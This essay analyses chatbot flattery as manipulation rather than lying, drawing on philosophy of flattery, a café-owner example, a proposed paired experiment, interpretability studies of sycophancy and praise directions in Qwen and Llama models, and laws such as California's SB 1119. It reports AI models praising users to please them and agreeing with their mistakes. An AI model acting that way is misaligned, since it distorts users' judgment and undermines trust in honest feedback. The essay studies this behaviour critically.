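Astell described how this might happen when men flatter women. Blank credits her with noticing that a flatterer can decide what counts as praiseworthy, which Eylon and Heyd leave out. Men praised women for the qualities that attracted men. Women came to think highly of themselves for these "smaller Matters", and of the men who praised them, and to undervalue their own virtue. A woman could therefore be vain about some things while having low self-esteem about others.

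Blank uses this to criticise the philosopher David Sachs, who separated self-esteem from self-respect. Self-esteem is how you rate your own qualities, and self-respect is your insistence that others respect your wishes and rights. Sachs held that a change in self-esteem gives you no reason to have more or less self-respect. But a woman who is wrong about which of her qualities matter may also be wrong about what is in her interest, and it is hard for her to defend interests she doesn't know she has.

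Suppose the café owner is good at writing menus and bargaining with suppliers, but would much rather be praised for the menus. They consult the chatbot once a week for a year. Every reply sets out the faults in their latest plan and adds one true compliment of the kind they like best. By the end of the year they have read about fifty compliments on their menus and none on their bargaining.

They might conclude that they have no gift for bargaining and pay somebody else to do it. The compliments would then have given them a false belief, much as genuine examples in the number-guessing experiment misled people who didn't know the examples had been selected. Or they might draw no conclusion and never find out how good they are at bargaining. They would then lack a true belief without having a false one, and philosophers disagree about whether keeping someone from a true belief is deception.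 Or they might know exactly how good they are at both bargaining and writing menus, and still spend their evenings rewriting the menu because that gets them praised.

Only the third possibility clearly involves no mistake, and even then someone might say that the owner has misjudged how much the menu matters. The self-knowledge part of the argument therefore mostly needs false or missing beliefs, as one would expect, since knowing yourself consists largely of having true beliefs about yourself.

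Flattery can make someone less independent without giving them false beliefs. After a year of weekly compliments, the owner might be unable to settle on a menu until the chatbot has praised it, even if they don't think that the chatbot is an expert on menus or that it admires them. Similarly, a person who can't face a party without a drink may have no false beliefs about alcohol. Eylon and Heyd say that people with enough inner resources to assess their own merits realistically aren't desperate for praise from outside. Regular praise might weaken those resources without changing what anyone believes.

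People can also lose something by seeing through flattery. Eylon and Heyd observe that powerful people sometimes become so suspicious that they can't accept any compliment at face value. *Flattery, Truth-telling, and Social Theory* goes further and holds that flatterers inevitably erode trust, which social life needs. Since earned praise and true praise chosen to please have the same wording, an owner who distrusts one will distrust the other, and will lose honest encouragement as a source of true beliefs. The loss is worse when the praise is indiscriminate, because an owner who knew that the chatbot chose its compliments to please, but only chose true ones, could go on believing them.

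There is little evidence that any of this happens with chatbots. Cheng and colleagues put dependence in the title of their paper, but they measured whether people wanted to use the chatbot again after a short exchange, which is much milder than being unable to choose a menu alone. Ibrahim and colleagues found no effect after three weeks on how people rated themselves against the average person, but that may be too short a time to change how people see themselves.

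Another objection is that praise often builds independence. Beginners who hear only about their faults may give up before they are any good, and a teacher who finds something true to praise usually helps them. But a good teacher chooses praise to help the pupil progress and gives less of it as the pupil needs less. Training on approval does not teach a system to cut back, because compliments keep earning approval after they have stopped being useful. A teacher, unlike the chatbot, would at some point have talked to the owner about their bargaining.

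Of the three arguments, this one gives the best reason to object to true praise chosen to please. The objection is to the habit, since a single such reply does no significant harm to the person who receives it. The argument also depends on regular praise of this kind making people worse at judging their own work, an effect that researchers could look for and might not find. If the effect doesn't exist, very little of the case against such praise remains.

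### The flattered person's share

Flattery doesn't work on people who don't care for it, which suggests that the people who enjoy it are partly responsible. Eylon and Heyd say that the moral badness of flattery is "a matter of the joint vice of the two parties". As support, they say that people feel stupid or angry when they discover that a swindler has cheated them, but embarrassed when they discover that flattery has impressed them, as though they had helped.

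Eylon and Heyd think that the person flattered is more responsible than the flatterer if that person has more power and is under less pressure, though we usually blame the flatterer more because he acts and the other person only listens. They cite the Israeli criminal code, in which the penalty for accepting a bribe is double the penalty for offering one. A boss who promotes only those who admire him teaches his employees to flatter him.

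A chatbot user can look like that boss. The user gives the orders, the program never refuses to listen, and it was trained on users' ratings to praise them. If we apply the rule about power this way, most of the blame for chatbot flattery falls on the people who enjoy it.

The women Astell wrote about also seemed to hold the power. Men courted them, sometimes from a lower social position, and made a show of devotion. Blank argues that such flattery only pretends to be obsequious. The man who sets the standards by which a woman judges herself has put himself above her, whatever their ranks. Astell has him say, "We who make the Idols, are the greater Deities". Men had also decided how girls were educated, so they helped produce the vanity they later flattered. Astell wrote that women who choose badly because someone misled them bear the loss, "but the Crime is the Deceivers".

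Chatbot users are closer to Astell's women than to the boss. They can give orders, but they don't decide which replies training will reward, and a single thumbs-up has almost no effect on the model's later behavior. The company sees all the ratings together and can change the training. The comparison is imperfect, since chatbot users weren't brought up to want a chatbot's praise, and Astell thought of the flatterer as a deceiver. But her point about who sets the terms doesn't depend on deception, and it puts most of the responsibility on the company.

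According to Eylon and Heyd, the eighteenth-century writer Bernard Mandeville thought that lawgivers had flattered all of humanity into behaving morally by telling people how far above the animals they were. He thought such praise worked because the wider the audience, the less anyone suspects the motive. Eylon and Heyd object that flattery of everybody is hardly flattery any more. Mandeville's point about suspicion may still apply to chatbots, which also flatter a wide audience, since few people would wonder why a program would flatter them in particular. If he is right, it is harder to blame users for not being on their guard.

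Users who write instructions asking for praise, knowing what it is worth, have chosen it and can fairly be held responsible for the consequences. A person who turns to a chatbot out of loneliness is less responsible. Eylon and Heyd describe the flattered person's fault as generally one of weakness rather than wickedness, and think it is often partly excused by how much other people's good opinion really matters.

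### Self-respect and a friendly machine

On a stricter view, users can wrong themselves by the way they talk to chatbots. *AI Mimicry and Human Dignity* argues this about human-like chatbots in general, whether or not they deceive anyone. It starts from the example of a stranger standing on your foot. When you tell him to move, you treat him as someone who can recognise your authority to make a demand, and you recognise that he could make the same sort of demand of you. If you recognise someone's authority over you and they can't recognise yours, the relationship is one of submission.

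Van der Rijt and colleagues compare chatbots to Incitatus, the horse that the emperor Caligula is said to have wanted to make a consul. The senators would have had to treat the horse's supposed opinions with respect, and the horse could not have respected theirs. That would have humiliated them, although a horse can't insult anybody. A chatbot appears to recognise a user's standing more convincingly than a horse could, but on this view it can't actually do so, because it has no moral attitudes. Someone who treats it as an equal, they argue, therefore lowers themselves and fails in a duty of self-respect.

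How serious this is depends on what people use the chatbot for. Asking for a weather forecast is harmless, because it is an order to a machine. Asking which reports about the Middle East are reliable is already doubtful, because it assumes that the chatbot can judge reliability. Complaining to a helpdesk chatbot is worse, because part of what we want from a complaint is a sincere admission that someone wronged us. Seeking advice has a similar problem, because a real adviser recognises us as people and can be blamed if the advice is bad. Companion chatbots are the most extreme case, because people use them as if they were friends or partners.

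By this standard, the café's owner went wrong as soon as they asked a chatbot whether to risk their savings, before receiving any compliment. All five replies are then equally suspect, including the earned praise and the plain facts about the rent. So the argument doesn't explain what is wrong with flattery in particular. At most it gives a reason not to value a chatbot's approval, deserved or not, as we would value a person's.

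There are good reasons to doubt that the owner has debased themselves. They may have used the chatbot as an elaborate reference book, which van der Rijt and colleagues admit would reduce the problem. They may also be playing along, as people do when they thank a toaster. The reply is that companies don't always present chatbots as make-believe, and that even savvy users may sometimes fall for the illusion of talking to a moral agent. But falling for an illusion means having a false belief, at least for a moment. Without a false belief, the best remaining objection is that people can be pressured into showing gratitude. Thanking a toaster is harmless, but it would be degrading if your employer insisted on it and wanted you to sound sincere. This objection doesn't apply to the owner, because nobody made them say thank you.

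The argument also implies a harsh judgment of people whom chatbots help. Van der Rijt and colleagues accept that companion chatbots may relieve loneliness, but reply that putting your interests above your dignity is a typical failure of self-respect. This will not persuade anyone who doubts that we have a duty to respect ourselves, or that a lonely person fails in it by enjoying a friendly message.

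Still, this is the only one of the arguments that gives much reason to object to bare enthusiasm. "A café! Oh, wow. Okay, let's get into it!" doesn't interfere with the owner's judgment about their savings, since the next sentence asks about the lease. It tells them nothing about their abilities, so it can't distort their view of themselves. It arguably imitates a friend's interest, but only slightly, and plenty of shop assistants greet people in much the same way. However, van der Rijt and colleagues worry about this kind of cue, and mention smiling emojis and phrases such as "I'm sorry", which invite us to respond as we would to a person. An excited "Oh, wow" does this more effectively than a compliment about the menu, which could have come from a report.

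If their argument is sound, bare enthusiasm from a chatbot is objectionable because it sounds human, whether or not it appeals to a wish for approval. An equally human expression of boredom would be objectionable too. Anyone not convinced that users owe it to themselves to be cool toward machines has little reason to object to a single "Oh, wow". They could still object to a company that put one at the start of every reply because users who saw it stayed longer, if it also made users reluctant to take their questions to anyone less enthusiastic.

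## What follows from calling it manipulation instead of lying

A company that treats flattery as lying only needs to find its chatbot's false compliments and train it to stop giving them. The chatbot could still give a true compliment about a café's menu or say "Oh, wow". A company that treats flattery as manipulation also has to find out how the remaining compliments affect people. The label also affects which fixes the company should expect to work and what a law against flattery should cover.

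### Measuring what praise does

Evaluators can test a chatbot for truthfulness by comparing its statements with the facts, and the reply with chosen true praise passes.

The compliment on the café's menu would also pass a test for excessive praise, because the menu deserves it. *Sycophantic Praise* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2026) judges praise by what the model is praising, how good the user's contribution is and how much ability one would expect from that user. On moral reasoning tasks, it puts the rate of sycophantic praise at 53.9% for GPT-5.4 and 67.7% for DeepSeek V4 Flash. The method catches a lot that fact-checkers would miss, since it is hard to show that "What a thoughtful way to see it" is false.

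A paired test would measure the reader instead of the reply. Researchers could run it like this:

1. Write a plain reply to the café's owner that sets out the rent, the missing reserve and the facts that make the menu good, such as that its eight dishes share most of their ingredients.
2. Copy the reply and add a sentence of praise: "This is a really well-thought-out menu." Add a neutral sentence of the same length to the plain version.
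3. Give each version to a different group of people, assigned at random, and ask them to treat the plan as their own.
4. Ask what they believe, including how good the plan is and how likely the café is to survive its first winter.
5. Ask whether they would invest.

Both versions have to include the facts about the menu. Otherwise the people who read the praise would know something the others didn't, and might invest for that reason.

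Suppose that 100 people read each version. Of those who read the plain reply, 40 decide to invest, and of those who read the praise, 55 do. Both groups give the plan the same average rating out of ten. (These numbers are invented.) Because chance decided who read the praise, nothing else should differ systematically between the groups. But the groups are small, and the margin of error on the gap is

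$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.40 \times 0.60}{100} + \frac{0.55 \times 0.45}{100}} \approx 0.14$$

or about 14 percentage points. The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1 point to 29. Measuring it to within 5 points would take about 750 people in each group.

If a larger test confirmed the gap, it would show that praise can change what people do with their savings without noticeably changing their opinion of the plan. At least 15 of every 100 people would have decided differently without the compliment, and more if it also put some people off investing. It would be impossible to identify them, because each person read only one version.

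Even if the study found this gap, the praise might still have created false beliefs. If ratings typically vary by two points, the margin of error on the difference between the groups' averages is about half a point, so a small change in opinion could go unnoticed. The ratings also cover only the plan. Nass's flattered participants thought better of their own work, and someone who decides they are a gifted restaurateur might put money into a plan they rate five out of ten. The researchers should also ask people to rate their own ability.

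It would not show that the extra investors made a mistake either. They probably did if the plan is mediocre, but some people are too timid with money, and a kind word might help them. To find out, researchers could replace the café with a small real-money bet with known odds, so that there is a right answer about whether to take it.

The test also can't distinguish flattery from earned praise with the same wording, which would produce the same gap. Calling the praise manipulation therefore requires evidence both that it changes decisions and that training selected it for being pleasant.

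### Correcting agreement and correcting praise

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it said it had made changes to reduce sycophancy. Ye and colleagues point out that the model was still substantially sycophantic on ELEPHANT, the benchmark for validation and indirectness. A company can reduce one behaviour while leaving another nearly unchanged.

*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, first published in September 2025, offers a possible explanation based on the models' internal workings. The researchers used simple problems with known answers, such as 18 − 12, and kept only those the model got right when asked neutrally. In each prompt, a user proposed a right or wrong answer. The researchers compared replies that agreed with a wrong answer (sycophantic agreement) with replies that agreed with a right one (genuine agreement). They also added exaggerated compliments, such as "You are fantastic",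 to some replies of each kind.

A language model processes text in a series of layers, and each layer represents the text as a long list of numbers. For each behaviour, the researchers averaged these lists over the replies that showed it and over the replies that didn't, then subtracted:

$$w = \text{average}(h \mid \text{behaviour present}) - \text{average}(h \mid \text{behaviour absent})$$

Here $h$ is the list of numbers for one reply, and $w$ is the direction for the behaviour. Suppose each list had only two numbers. If replies with praise averaged (3, 1) and replies without it averaged (1, 1), the direction for praise would be the difference, (2, 0). If the direction for agreement were (0, 2), the two directions would be at right angles, and adding the praise direction to the model's internal state would not change the number associated with agreement.

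The researchers compared the directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles. The similarity between praise and either kind of agreement stayed below 0.2 in every layer. The directions for the two kinds of agreement were nearly identical in the early layers (about 0.99) but almost at right angles by layer 25 (about 0.07). So the model apparently distinguishes between agreeing with a right answer and agreeing with a wrong one, even though the replies can look the same.

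The researchers then added these directions to the model's state while it was answering, to see whether they could change one behaviour without changing the others. The table shows the average change across layers, in percentage points.

| Model | Direction added | Change in that behaviour | Largest change in another behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Sycophantic agreement | 16.63 | 1.02 |
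| Qwen3-30B | Praise | 9.34 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3-4B | Sycophantic agreement | 10.40 | 1.51 |
| Qwen3-4B | Praise | 3.86 | 0.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sycophantic agreement | 7.09 | 0.55 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Praise | 38.75 | 7.89 |

The separation is clear in the Qwen models but less so in Llama, where changing praise moved another behaviour by almost 8 points. In longer conversations where a user keeps pressing a false assumption, adding the agreement direction made Qwen3-30B give way sooner but didn't change how often it gave praise.

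If flattery and agreement with users' mistakes are separate behaviors in commercial chatbots, training a chatbot to stand by correct answers may not reduce its flattery, and one that has stopped complimenting people might still agree with their mistakes.

The evidence about praise is weaker than the evidence about agreement. The researchers wrote the compliments themselves, and their realistic benchmarks tested agreement. They also counted all exaggerated praise as sycophantic, whether or not the user deserved it, so their results can't show whether a model internally distinguishes true praise chosen to flatter from earned praise. Adjusting a model's internal state is much more precise than ordinary training, which can change many behaviours at once. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, for example, found that models trained only to be warmer also agreed with more of their users' errors.

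How finely a company should divide up sycophancy may depend on the model. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, July 2026) separates two kinds. In factual sycophancy, the model corrects a false claim but gives in when the user pushes back. In opinion sycophancy, it starts out neutral and then adopts the user's view. The researchers trained a simple classifier to recognise one kind from the model's internal activity and tested it on the other, using a score where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

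In Google's Gemma-3-12B, a classifier trained on facts scored 0.98 on facts and 0.91 on opinions. In Llama-3.1-8B the scores were 0.91 and 0.61, so what it had learned about facts was little help with opinions. Correcting factual and opinion sycophancy separately also worked better in Llama than making a single combined adjustment. The lowest rate of opinion sycophancy that the researchers could reach without spoiling the replies was 7% with separate adjustments and 14% with a combined one. For factual sycophancy the difference was smaller, 9% compared with 11%. They didn't study praise, but their results suggest that kinds of sycophancy that are clearly separate in one model may not be in another.

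*When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, the May 2026 proposal that sycophancy must involve a loss of epistemic integrity, focuses instead on what all forms of sycophancy have in common. It describes sycophancy as a boundary failure, in which a model goes so far in getting along with the user that it stops being a reliable judge. In one example, a user complains that their advisor is overreacting and asks whether a paper's introduction is ready for a top conference. A reply may praise the introduction and suggest checking it for likely objections, but it is sycophantic if it calls the advisor too cautious and advises against much revision.

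This is compatible with the studies of model internals, because behaviours with different causes can fail in the same way. But developers would correct the behaviour differently, reducing the reward for pleasing users only where pleasing them gets in the way of the truth or of a correction they need. The café reply corrects the owner on both counts, so developers would still reward its compliment, even if a paired test found that it swayed 15 people in 100.

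### Whether disclosure helps

An owner who wrongly believes that the numbers are solid needs to hear that they aren't. Correcting a false belief doesn't always undo its effects, but it is at least the right kind of remedy. It is less obvious what to tell an owner who believes nothing false.

The company could add a notice saying, "This assistant includes compliments because people like them." If the owner had misunderstood why the compliment was there, the notice would correct that. But people who knew why a computer or a shop was flattering them still responded to the flattery, so the notice may not change the owner's pleasure or its effects.

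Adding a third group to the paired test, which would read both the praise and the notice, could help settle this. If only about 40 of 100 invested, the compliment's effect probably depended on what people believed about it, which would support the view that flattery deceives. If 55 still invested, the notice would have failed, and a company couldn't defend itself by saying it had told everyone. The researchers should ask the participants again a few days later, because the department store's leaflet seemed to regain its influence after a delay.

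Disclosure can also lead people to disbelieve praise that is true. A better remedy might be to ask people whether they want encouragement, or to leave out compliments when someone asks about their savings. Both reduce the flattery itself, so they work even if people can't discount it.

### Flattery in law

In the summer of 2026, California came close to defining sycophancy by its effect on people's autonomy. The bill, SB 1119, concerns children's use of companion chatbots, which can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations. *SB 1119* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a 1 July hearing, gives the definitions as they then stood. "Sycophantic" meant validating a user's preferences or desires "for the primary purpose or effect of optimizing engagement". "Excessively sycophantic" meant doing so to a degree likely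 to have the substantial effect of subverting or impairing the user's autonomy, decision-making or choice.

Neither definition mentions truth, and the words "or effect" avoid the question of whether a chatbot or its developer has a motive. This is close to treating flattery as manipulation. The committee's analysis makes the connection explicit by contrasting sycophancy with hallucination, in which a model introduces falsehoods, and by quoting a letter in which 42 state attorneys general called sycophantic outputs "dark patterns".

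In May, Ye and colleagues reported similar language in two other proposals, California's AB 2392 and New York's A10379. They objected that the bills didn't specify which behaviours impair people's autonomy, which a company would need to know to comply. A paired test could supply some of that information, but a legislature would still have to decide whether a 15-point gap counts as impairment, and whether a cheerful photograph in an advertisement does.

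The version of SB 1119 that the governor approved on 10 September 2026 no longer contained the definitions. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), requires companies that let children use companion chatbots to take reasonable measures to prevent "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context". The phrase about impairing autonomy remains only in the definition of a dark pattern, and the ban on dark patterns covers only the design of safety features and controls. The main duties begin on 1 July 2027. Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one.

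The new wording can cover true praise if it is out of proportion, so it still isn't a rule about honesty. One compliment on a good menu is probably in proportion, but fifty in a year might not be. "Oh, wow" contains no praise, so the clause wouldn't cover it, though the same list covers chatbots that claim to be capable of emotion. Adults may benefit as well as minors, because a company that doesn't determine its users' ages has to give everyone these protections. The law also requires periodic reminders that the chatbot is an AI, but giving them doesn't satisfy the rule on flattery.

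The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has a broader ban that has applied since February 2025. It covers AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only under several further conditions:

- The technique has the aim or the effect of materially distorting a person's behaviour.
- It does so by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
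- As a result, they take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
- The decision causes significant harm to them or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

The act lists manipulative and deceptive techniques separately, so a regulator wouldn't have to find a falsehood. False praise that led the owner to lose their savings might well meet the conditions, but true but selective praise probably wouldn't. The 15 extra investors made a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made, and some may lose a lot of money, but it is hard to argue that a reply that explained the rent and the missing reserve left them less able to make an informed decision. It is also doubtful whether a habit that emerged from ratings is "purposefully" manipulative. Another ban in the act covers exploiting people's vulnerabilities, but only those due to age, disability or social or economic situation, not the wish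 for approval.

### The case for keeping the honesty label

The best reason to keep treating flattery as a problem of honesty is that falsehoods are easier to verify than manipulation. A company can check thousands of replies against known answers overnight, whereas a paired test needs about 1,500 people to measure the effect of a single compliment to within 5 points. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* acknowledges that defining sycophancy by factual accuracy gives researchers relatively objective and reproducible criteria, but argues that they would then miss failures to challenge a user's assumptions.

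"Manipulation" is also vague. Philosophers' accounts of it differ on three of the five café replies, and experts don't apply even the narrower word "sycophantic" consistently. In the survey by Ye and colleagues, the reliability of a single expert's ratings was only 0.18, where 1 would be perfect. A company accused of manipulation could therefore find an expert to say that it hadn't manipulated anyone.

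Written rules can reduce the vagueness. In a small pilot for the boundary proposal, three people applied its conditions to 48 examples. Their agreement on the final verdict was 0.67, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, which is about the lowest figure that researchers normally accept for tentative conclusions. They agreed more about whether a reply had reduced epistemic integrity (0.72) than about whether the user had given a cue (0.46). But the rules concern epistemic integrity, which is closer to honesty than to manipulation, so the pilot doesn't show that people could agree about who has been manipulated.

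A rule against manipulation could also do harm if cautious companies stopped their chatbots from encouraging anyone.

These are good reasons to put honesty first, since false praise is the worst case and everybody agrees that it is wrong. But they don't show that true praise is harmless, just as a pollutant isn't safe because it is hard to measure. California's final wording suggests a compromise of regulating behaviour visible in the replies, without requiring proof of a falsehood or of impaired autonomy. "Disproportionate" is vague too, but a court can read the conversation and form a view.

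Companies could also do more paired testing than you would expect from the numbers, because they already try out new models on some of their users. Before releasing the GPT-4o update, for example, OpenAI could have asked some consenting users in its trial what they decided to do after reading the model's advice.
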